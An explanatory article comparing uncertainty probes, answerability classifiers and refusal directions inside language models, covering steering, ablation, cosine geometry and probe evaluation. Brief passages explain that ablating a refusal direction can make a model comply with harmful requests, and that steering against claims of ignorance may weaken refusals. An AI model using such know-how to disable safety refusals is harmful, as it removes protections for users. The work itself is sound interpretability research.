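# Uncertainty and answerability probes compared with refusal directions in language models

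## What is a direction inside a language model, and how are two of them compared?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes decline to answer for different reasons, and researchers have looked inside the models for the signals that go with each. An uncertainty probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to estimate whether the model is about to get a question right. An answerability probe estimates whether the question has an answer at all. A refusal direction is a pattern in the same numbers that controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. Direct comparisons between these tools date only from 2026 and use small models whose weights anyone can download.

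A language model shows *epistemic abstention* when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer. It shows *safety refusal* when it declines because compliance would do harm or break a policy. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example prompt for each. Asked who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, a well-behaved model says it does not know the book. Asked for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, it declines because the instructions could help a burglar.

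A model's statement that it doesn't know an answer can read almost like its refusal of a harmful request. If the same internal signal produces both, a developer who steers the model to claim ignorance less often may also weaken its refusals, a risk that Itai and colleagues raise. Otherwise, developers can tune the two behaviours separately.

### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its *hidden state*, or activation. Qwen3-4B, the small model on which Itai and colleagues did most of their work, has 36 layers, and each of its hidden states has 2,560 numbers. A list of 2,560 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, so we can talk about directions in that space.

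Each layer adds to the hidden state and leaves the old contents in place. If h(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and f(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. This running total is the *residual stream*. Whatever an early layer writes into it stays available to later layers, unless one of them writes something that cancels it.

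Research on how models decline to answer mostly examines the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. A token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) points out that the model also uses this state to pick the first word of its reply.

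A *direction* is a vector in this space along which some property of the prompt or the coming reply varies. If r̂ is a direction scaled to length 1, the projection h·r̂ gives how far the state h lies along it. We calculate the projection by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest recipe is *difference in means*. Collect prompts that have the property and prompts that lack it, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract:

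r = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. This needs no training. The catch is that the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the groups on average. If the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, differences of topic, length and phrasing end up in r as well. Itai and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts that share a template, so that the lock-picking tutorial sits opposite a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan, and whatever the pair has in common cancels. Directions from 64 such pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from unmatched datasets did.

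A *linear probe* is a classifier that researchers train on hidden states. It gives each state a score,

s(h) = w·h + b

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until states with the property score high and the others score low. Logistic regression, the usual kind, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Since w is itself a vector in hidden-state space, a probe defines a direction too.

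Probes are usually graded by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is informative only on examples that weren't used in training. Hidden states have thousands of numbers, and when the training set has fewer examples than that, as it often does, a probe can separate almost any two groups of training examples. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning would mention a hint planted in the prompt. The probes always scored 1.00 on the training data, but on new questions from GPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, the probes for single hints scored 0.61 to 0.70.

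### Steering and ablation

A high AUROC shows that the hidden state contains information about the label, but not that the model uses that information along that direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a direction in Qwen-1.5B that predicted its label significantly better than chance, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) introduces the term "dead weight" for a direction that a probe relies heavily on but that has almost no effect on the model's output.

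To test for cause, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + m·r̂

A positive m promotes the property and a negative m suppresses it. *Ablation* removes the component of the state that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·r̂)·r̂

after which the projection on r̂ is exactly zero. If adding a direction makes a model decline harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model comply with harmful ones, that is good evidence that the direction controls refusal.

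The number m is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a model's hidden states, which varies widely between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examined layers where the typical length is about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, about 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A push of 10 units is therefore about as long as a typical hidden state in the Llama model, but only about 0.025% of that length in the Gemma model.

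Large pushes can also disturb a model regardless of their direction. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found that random directions had little effect when the push was shorter than the state itself. When the push was about 1.2 times as long as the state, one of three random directions turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers. A steering experiment therefore needs random pushes of the same size for comparison. Sadeghi and Becker go further and compare directions using pushes with equal side effects, which they measure as the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral text.

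### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The standard measure of how far two directions agree is their *cosine similarity*:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The lengths drop out.

In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A random vector of length 1 has about 1/d of its squared length along each of the d axes, so its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in size. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the short derivation. This typical size is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.020 for the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B. Published cosines between directions for not knowing and directions for refusing harmful requests range from about 0.05 to 0.79. Even 0.05 would be three times the size expected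 by chance in 4,096 dimensions.

The 1/√d rule can make a cosine look more unusual than it is, because it assumes directions drawn evenly from the whole space, and real hidden states do not fill that space. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream clusters in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between the additions of neighbouring layers, on unrelated tokens, had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice what the rule predicts.

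In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found a much larger gap in Qwen3-14B. They took one difference-in-means direction and measured its cosine with 320 random directions of each of several kinds. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014 for directions drawn from the whole space, and 0.34, close to 1/√8, for directions drawn from the eight dimensions along which the model's states vary most. They also rebuilt the direction from its own prompt pairs with the sign of each pair flipped at random, which ought to destroy the concept. The cosines of these scrambled directions with the original had a standard deviation of 0.58, and a quarter of them were above 0.5. So a cosine of 0.2 between two directions is too large to be a coincidence between random directions in the full space, but it could still come from a few broad axes along which all the model's states vary, whatever the topic.

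What a cosine does tell exactly is how much a push along one direction moves the state along another. If â and b̂ both have length 1, then

(h + m·â)·b̂ − h·b̂ = m·cos(a, b)

Pushing a model's state 10 units along a direction for not knowing also moves it along the safety-refusal direction, by 2 units if the cosine between the two directions is 0.2 and by 7.5 units if it is 0.75. The same arithmetic applies to ablation, where removing a component of 10 units along one direction reduces the component along the other by 2 or 7.5 units.

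Behaviour follows this rule well, though not perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that a push matters only through its component along the difference in means, and used this to predict how strongly each of 14 directions would steer truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or better in all six cases, but the predicted strengths were sometimes off. For sentiment in Qwen, one direction steered 1.51 times as strongly as the difference in means, compared with a predicted 1.19, so the perpendicular part of the push also contributed to the effect. Nguyen and colleagues found cases where the cosines between directions did not match their effects on behaviour. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions from different datasets had moderate cosines with one another but mostly no effect on behaviour. In Gemma-3 12B, a direction from an early layer worked on other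 datasets without aligning with the directions from those datasets.

### Why a probe and a difference in means disagree

Researchers who run both recipes on the same data often get quite different directions. The difference in means joins the centres of the two groups. A probe looks for the direction along which the groups overlap least, so it has to take account of how widely each group scatters. In the ideal case, where both groups have the same bell-shaped scatter, the best probe is

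w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the states vary within a group. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the axes on which the scatter is wide.

In a two-dimensional example, the group averages differ by 1 unit horizontally and 2 units vertically, so the difference in means is (1, 2). Within each group, the variance is 1 horizontally and 16 vertically, and the axes are uncorrelated. Dividing each entry of the difference by the variance on its axis gives the probe direction, (1, 0.125). The probe gives little weight to the vertical axis, where the averages differ most, because the scatter there is large relative to the difference. The cosine between the two directions is 0.55, an angle of 56 degrees, even though both are computed correctly from the same data.

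*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows that a direction can separate true statements from false ones well and still work poorly for steering. Suppose a model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Logistic regression will find a direction tilted away from the truth direction, because the tilt reduces interference from the other feature. This improves classification but makes the direction less effective for steering. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions learned from statements about cities, steering with the difference in means moved the model 77% of the way from treating false statements as false to treating them as true. The logistic-regression direction moved it only 13% of the way, although the two directions classified about equally well.

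The same split appears in newer models. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. They also tested a range of directions, and the direction at the probe end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. Kazei compared the two methods on refusals and wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B and found a cosine of 0.46 between their directions.

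If the direction for not knowing comes from a probe's weights and the refusal direction comes from a difference in means, a cosine of 0.3 between them may reflect the methods as much as the concepts. Two methods applied to a single concept sometimes produce directions with a cosine no higher than that.

### How later layers can link perpendicular directions

The arithmetic of the cosine holds at the layer where the push lands. Later layers then transform the state, and nothing obliges them to preserve angles. Imagine one neuron in a later layer that adds up the projections on two perpendicular directions and responds only above a threshold:

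output = max(0, h·â + h·b̂ − 5)

If both projections start at zero, a push of 10 units along either â or b̂ produces an output of 5, even though the cosine between the two directions is zero. If this neuron promotes refusal, either push promotes refusal. A push of 4 units along only one direction doesn't change the output, so an experiment that uses only small pushes could miss this shared effect.

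Kazei's experiments compared pushes along two directions. One was the refusal direction from a probe. The other was a sparse autoencoder feature, which is one of many learned directions into which researchers decompose a hidden state, with few of them active at once. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25, which puts them about 76 degrees apart, yet a large enough push along either one made all or nearly all of the wrong answers open like refusals. The first word of a reply is the one that scores highest among all the words in the vocabulary, so each push needed only a large enough component towards the words that open a refusal.

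Steering can also activate parts of a network that stay inactive on ordinary prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these "hidden pathways", which switch on when an intervention moves the hidden state outside its natural range. Steering along a direction for not knowing might trigger safety refusals through such a pathway, which would be weak evidence that the model connects not knowing with safety refusal without steering.

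### Signs, and what a direction captures

A *correctness direction* points from questions the model will get wrong towards questions it will get right, or towards knowing. A *safety-refusal direction* points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, and adding it makes the model decline. If not knowing and refusing shared a signal, these two directions would have a negative cosine. An *answerability direction*, despite its name, points towards unanswerable questions, so the same overlap would give it a positive cosine with the safety-refusal direction. Reversing a direction flips the sign of its cosines but leaves their magnitude unchanged.

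It is harder to tell what the label on a direction refers to. A direction may capture a state (such as lacking the fact), the decision to decline, or a particular wording. In Kazei's data, for example, Qwen3-1.7B begins nearly all of its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The state, decision and wording usually occur together, but a model that lacks a fact can also make one up, and a model can start with the words of a refusal and then answer anyway.

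Sadeghi and Becker's direction for "unknown" combines not knowing an answer with declining to give one. They counted a question as unknown when none of a model's six answers to it was correct, and "I don't know" did not count as correct. Abstentions made up 82% of the unknown group in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma. As they acknowledge, the difference in means therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. If such a direction had a high cosine similarity with a safety refusal direction, the reason might be only that both represent declining to answer.

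Kazei's steering results separate the decision to refuse from the wording of a refusal. With a push towards refusal almost as long as the hidden state itself, 97% of 30 previously wrong answers opened with refusal wording, but only 30% became refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without steering its hidden state, produced refusals 37% of the time, which is about the same given so few questions. A push the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. So this direction controls how the reply opens and leaves the model's knowledge of the fact largely unaffected. Kazei did not test whether this direction coincides with the one for safety refusal.

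## What do correctness probes and semantic-entropy probes detect?

Researchers mostly train uncertainty probes on one of two labels. Correctness probes use whether the model answered the question correctly, and semantic-entropy probes use how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Both kinds of probe can give a score before the model starts writing its answer. Declining to answer can affect both labels, though neither measures it directly, because a reply of "I don't know" is still marked right or wrong and still has a meaning.

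### Training a model to predict its own success

Predicting correctness from the question alone became prominent in 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know". They then added a small output layer and trained it together with the rest of the network, whereas a modern probe leaves the model unchanged.

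Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They point out in a footnote that such a classifier might learn how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model knows the answer. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, and found that each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's.

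### The correctness direction

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for the same information in six unmodified models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a question, saved the hidden state at the last token, and then let the model answer. They took the difference, w, between the mean hidden states for questions answered correctly and incorrectly, and scored each new question by projecting its hidden state onto w. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the best layer for each model, learned w from other TriviaQA questions, and tested it on held-out trivia and five other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for each.

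| Model | TriviaQA | Country of a city | Birth year of a notable person | Olympic gold medals | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
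| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction needs little data. About 160 questions gave a usable one, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000. It also beat the obvious alternative of asking the model how confident it is, which gave an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64 on TriviaQA. (There are exceptions elsewhere: on simple arithmetic, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.913.)

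The trivia direction barely predicts correctness on GSM8K. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K in hindsight raises the AUROC to between 0.55 and 0.68. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning about numbers may rely on different internal signals. The set-up was also hard, since the example answers in the prompt gave only a final number, and the models solved just 11 to 44% of the problems.

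This result is about transfer, so it does not show that hidden states lack a signal for success at maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on maths problems and reached an average AUROC of 0.84 across three maths datasets with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For programming, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt will pass its tests.

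The signal gets harder to find when a model reasons at length before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its success rate on maths rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network used as the probe still scored 0.76 at the highest level, so much of the information remained in the hidden state but no longer lay along a single direction.

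Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also learned a separate direction from each dataset and compared them. The directions from the small datasets were mostly perpendicular to one another, except those for cities and notable people, which were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. The researchers conclude that some of these directions capture dataset-specific cues that happen to correlate with correctness in that dataset.

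That matters for any comparison with refusal, because it means a model may have no single correctness direction to compare. If a and b are perpendicular correctness directions and r is a refusal direction, geometry requires

cos(r, a)² + cos(r, b)² ≤ 1

so a refusal direction with a cosine of 0.8 to one of them can have a cosine of at most 0.6 to the other. It could also be perpendicular to the second one. A published cosine between "correctness" and "refusal" therefore describes one dataset's version of correctness.

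### Where "I don't know" falls on the correctness direction

The prompts in *No Answer Needed* asked for an answer in a fixed format, but some models occasionally replied "I don't know". Those questions scored at the low extreme of the correctness direction, below the questions the model answered incorrectly. When asked for the birth year of Victoria, a member of the German royal family, Mistral 7B said it didn't know, and the question had one of the lowest scores. Among the questions it answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also measures confidence, and that a model says it doesn't know only when its confidence is very low.

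This is a plausible reading, but the correlation doesn't show that the direction causes abstention. To begin with, the labels build in some of the correlation. The training data counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer. If such replies make up a fraction q of the incorrect group, then

w = (1 − q)·[mean(correct) − mean(wrong attempts)] + q·[mean(correct) − mean("I don't know")]

The second term points away from the abstentions by construction. If q is small, this term has little effect on the direction unless the abstentions lie very far from everything else. Retraining the direction without the abstentions would show how much they matter, but the paper reports no such test.

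A common cause could also explain the pattern. The model may recall little about an obscure name, which could lower the score and also, through another part of the hidden state, produce an "I don't know". Moving the state along w would then change the score but not the reply, much as removing a predictive direction from Qwen-1.5B left its behaviour unchanged. Steering towards low scores on questions the model normally answers would test this, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues only observed the hidden states.

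### Semantic entropy

A correctness label requires someone to know the right answer. Semantic entropy doesn't, because it measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed it to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of their examples, a model given the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

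The calculation has three steps. First, draw several answers to the same question, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of words. Second, group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. Third, take the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. This is the discrete version. The original version also weights each answer by the probability that the model assigns to it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

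Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times and it says Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers have an entropy of 0 if they all share one meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differ in meaning. An entropy of 0.90 is equivalent to an even spread over about two and a half meanings.

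Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Implementations also use different models to judge whether one answer implies another, as *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, notes about its own version. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that entropy from the usual number of samples tends to be too low, because small samples miss some meanings. A meaning that the model would give 5% of the time is missing from about 60% of ten-answer samples.

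Despite this, semantic entropy predicts errors well. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task. A correctness probe on the final hidden state averaged 0.687 and did worse when it was trained and tested on questions from different datasets.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Drawing ten answers costs about ten times as much as drawing one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single hidden state. They computed the entropy of each training question from ten sampled answers and turned it into a yes-or-no label, "high" or "low". The cut-off γ is the value that makes the two groups as tight as possible, that is, the value that minimises

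Σ_low (H − mean H of the low group)² + Σ_high (H − mean H of the high group)²

They then trained a logistic regression to predict the labels. The threshold γ depends on the dataset, so an entropy of 0.90 nats can count as high in a dataset of easy questions and low in a dataset of hard ones.

The probes used the hidden state at either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. They predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of the answer, depending on the model and dataset, and did only slightly worse at the end of the prompt. So the hidden state already contains information about how much the model's answers would vary before the model generates the first word.

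The practical purpose of a semantic-entropy probe is to predict wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues compared it with a correctness probe on this task, mostly at the end of the answer. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, neither probe had a clear advantage. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the correctness probe to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probe. When the test dataset was absent from the training data, the entropy probe did better in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Both kinds of probe did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten generated answers.

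Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why semantic-entropy probes transfer better than correctness probes. First, semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model and on noisy grading. Second, a correctness probe may learn which subjects in the training data the model is good at, which doesn't help on a different set of questions. The second explanation is consistent with correctness directions from different datasets being nearly perpendicular.

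### What each label misses

Semantic entropy does not depend on which answer is right. If the model in the Australian example had said Sydney six times and Canberra three times, the entropy would still be 0.90 nats. If it had said Sydney ten times, the entropy would be zero even though every answer was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with errors of this kind, such as common misconceptions learned from training data.

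A correctness label has the opposite weakness, because it can hide the model's uncertainty when it is based on a single answer. In the original example, Canberra is the model's most frequent answer, so a single attempt will probably be right, and the question then gets the same label as one the model always answers correctly. Kadavath and colleagues' repeated labels preserve the uncertainty, since they would mark this question "I know" 60% of the time, but many later probes use only one answer per question.

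Abstentions are labeled differently under correctness and semantic entropy. If a model answers "I don't know" in all ten samples, the answers share one meaning, so its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a fact it knows perfectly. Under a correctness label, the same question counts as an error. If a dataset contains many abstentions, its correctness direction will therefore partly separate answering from declining, as happened with Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" direction. A semantic-entropy direction from the same data would group consistent abstentions with confident answers. The two directions could then have quite different cosines with a refusal direction, even if the model had only one internal signal of uncertainty.

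In newer models, sampled semantic entropy and correctness probes agree only in part. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on TriviaQA. The last column of the table shows the rank correlation between their scores, which would be 1 if both put the questions in the same order.

| Model | AUROC of correctness probe | AUROC of semantic entropy | Rank correlation |
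|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |

In Qwen3 4B, a large share of questions had almost zero entropy, including some the model answered correctly and some it answered with confident errors. The correctness probe gave those questions a range of scores, often with higher risk for the errors. Phillips and colleagues also combined the probe with each of several entropy measures, including a semantic-entropy probe. Averaged over the four models, the combination detected errors better than the entropy measure alone on all three datasets.

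The difference matters most for a system that should answer only when it is very likely to be right. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no threshold on the entropy measures alone brought the error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question. Adding the correctness probe lowered the error rate the system could reach without declining that often. In this experiment, an outside rule withholds the answer when a score is too high, so the results don't show that the model itself uses either signal to decline.

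A model's hidden state can contain signs of an error even when the model is confident in its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions with its single most likely answer and then asked it to check that answer. Among the wrong answers, the probability of the answer's words did not predict which ones the model would flag as wrong (AUROC 0.48). A probe on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer predicted this with an AUROC of at least 0.89. However, the probe predicted the model's own verdict, which was often mistaken, as the model accepted 68% of its wrong answers.

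Failing to recognise a name is different from giving unstable answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, compares semantic entropy with a measure of how spread out the model's activations are in a single pass. The activation measure was better at telling real entities from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was better at predicting whether answers were correct.

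### How much of the signal comes from the question's text?

A hidden state at the end of a question contains a lot of information about the question. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can score well by telling the two subjects apart, without detecting whether the model knows the fact in question. A probe can also score better by recognizing yes-or-no questions, since guessing gets half of them right.

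Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They gave only the questions to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Even without access to LLaMA's hidden states, the classifier had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

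On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.826 and a probe on LLaMA's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.888. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the text classifier fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. Most of the original score had therefore come from the text, but the probe's lead grew from 6 points to 13. This lead is only a rough estimate of what the model's own state contributes, because AUROCs do not strictly add up.

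Simple text measures also do fairly well on maths and code. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.64, well below the hidden-state probe's 0.84. The gap was smaller on programming problems, where word frequencies scored 0.86 and the probe 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. For one DeepSeek model, word frequencies scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. In the study of code correctness, prompt length alone scored 0.657. To rule out length as the explanation for their probe's 0.881, the researchers removed the part of each hidden-state dimension that a linear function of prompt length could predict.

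Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained baseline classifiers on text embeddings of the questions from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, the best of these beat the correctness direction for all six language models. On the other factual datasets the correctness direction usually did better, for example by about 7 to 22 points on cities. They take this as evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's own ability that the text lacks. Some of the advantage may come from the type of classifier, because a difference in means is very simple and simple classifiers often transfer better. In their results, decision trees on the text embeddings did better than logistic regression on TriviaQA but worse on cities, notable people and medals.

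A fairer comparison applies the same probing method to the hidden states of two different models. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For instance, to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and another on Gemma's for the same questions. Probes on a model's own states had no reliable advantage on the full test sets. But the two models being compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal of Gemma's own success would usually predict Llama's as well.

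They therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success better than the other model's states did. In a follow-up that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers, and up to about 0.08 at the best layer. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as we would expect if it came from recalling facts. There was no advantage on maths questions.

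This is good evidence that hidden states contain information specific to the model, but it doesn't show how much. Choosing questions on which the models differ puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it learned from the other model's own success now leads to wrong predictions. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the names and nouns in factual questions accounted for a substantial part of the predictive power on their own. A correctness direction for trivia probably largely measures how familiar or difficult the topic is, and to a lesser extent whether this model can recall this fact.

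Semantic-entropy probes have had fewer tests of this kind. Kossen and colleagues found one shortcut in the biomedical dataset BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. The probe for Llama-2-7B scored very high on BioASQ even in the earliest layers, probably because recognising the type of question was enough. They also added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA prompt. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of high entropy fell too, although its training data had contained no such passages. The estimates thus followed a real change in the model's certainty, but the passages also changed the text of the prompts, and the probe may have been responding to that.

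## What do answerability classifiers detect, and does steering with them cause abstention?

An answerability label records whether a question has an answer, so researchers can assign it without running the model, usually by reading the question and any passage that comes with it. Labeling a question by correctness or semantic entropy requires running the model on it.

### Ways a question can lack an answer

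In most of this research, a question is unanswerable because the passage the model has to answer from omits the answer. In an example from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, the question is which architectural style came after Early Gothic, but the passage gives the one that came before it, Norman.

A question can also rest on a false premise, such as "Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize?" (he accepted it). A problem can be underspecified, as in an example from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) where the equations give n = 17 and u = 38 but the problem is to find n × t. A question can also concern an invented entity, like the novel *Starlight Reverie*. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) covers a stricter case called structural impossibility, where a formal rule excludes any answer. For instance, the cotangent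 of −540° is undefined, but language models sometimes give it as 0.

These cases call for different replies, since a false premise needs correcting and an underspecified problem needs the missing number. The hidden states differ too. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises, and found cosine similarities of only 0.24 to 0.57.

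### Answerable questions and known answers

A question is answerable if its passage contains the answer, whether or not the model has already learned it. One question in these datasets asks when the NBA added the three-point line, but its passage is about a soccer league. The correct label is "unanswerable", although many models have learned that the answer is 1979. RepLiQA uses documents that were written for the dataset and appear nowhere on the web. A question about which event a certain café organises is answerable there if the passage names the event, but no model could have learned the answer from another source.

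Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" label records whether any of a model's six replies was correct, so it does not measure answerability. All 4,000 of their questions have recorded answers, so an answerability label would put them all in one group. The label also measures knowledge imperfectly, because a model may know a fact and still decline or get it wrong in all six replies. The labels for the three models only partly agree, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

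Some datasets mix answerability with knowledge. In one of Heindrich and colleagues' test sets, a short text mentions an actor and the question asks for the actor's age, which the text never gives. They label the question answerable if the actor is one of 1,000 popular actors, such as Gerard Butler, and unanswerable if they invented the name by combining a common first name and surname. A classifier that does well on this set has learned which names the model recognises, which is closer to knowledge than to answerability.

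### The first probes for answerability

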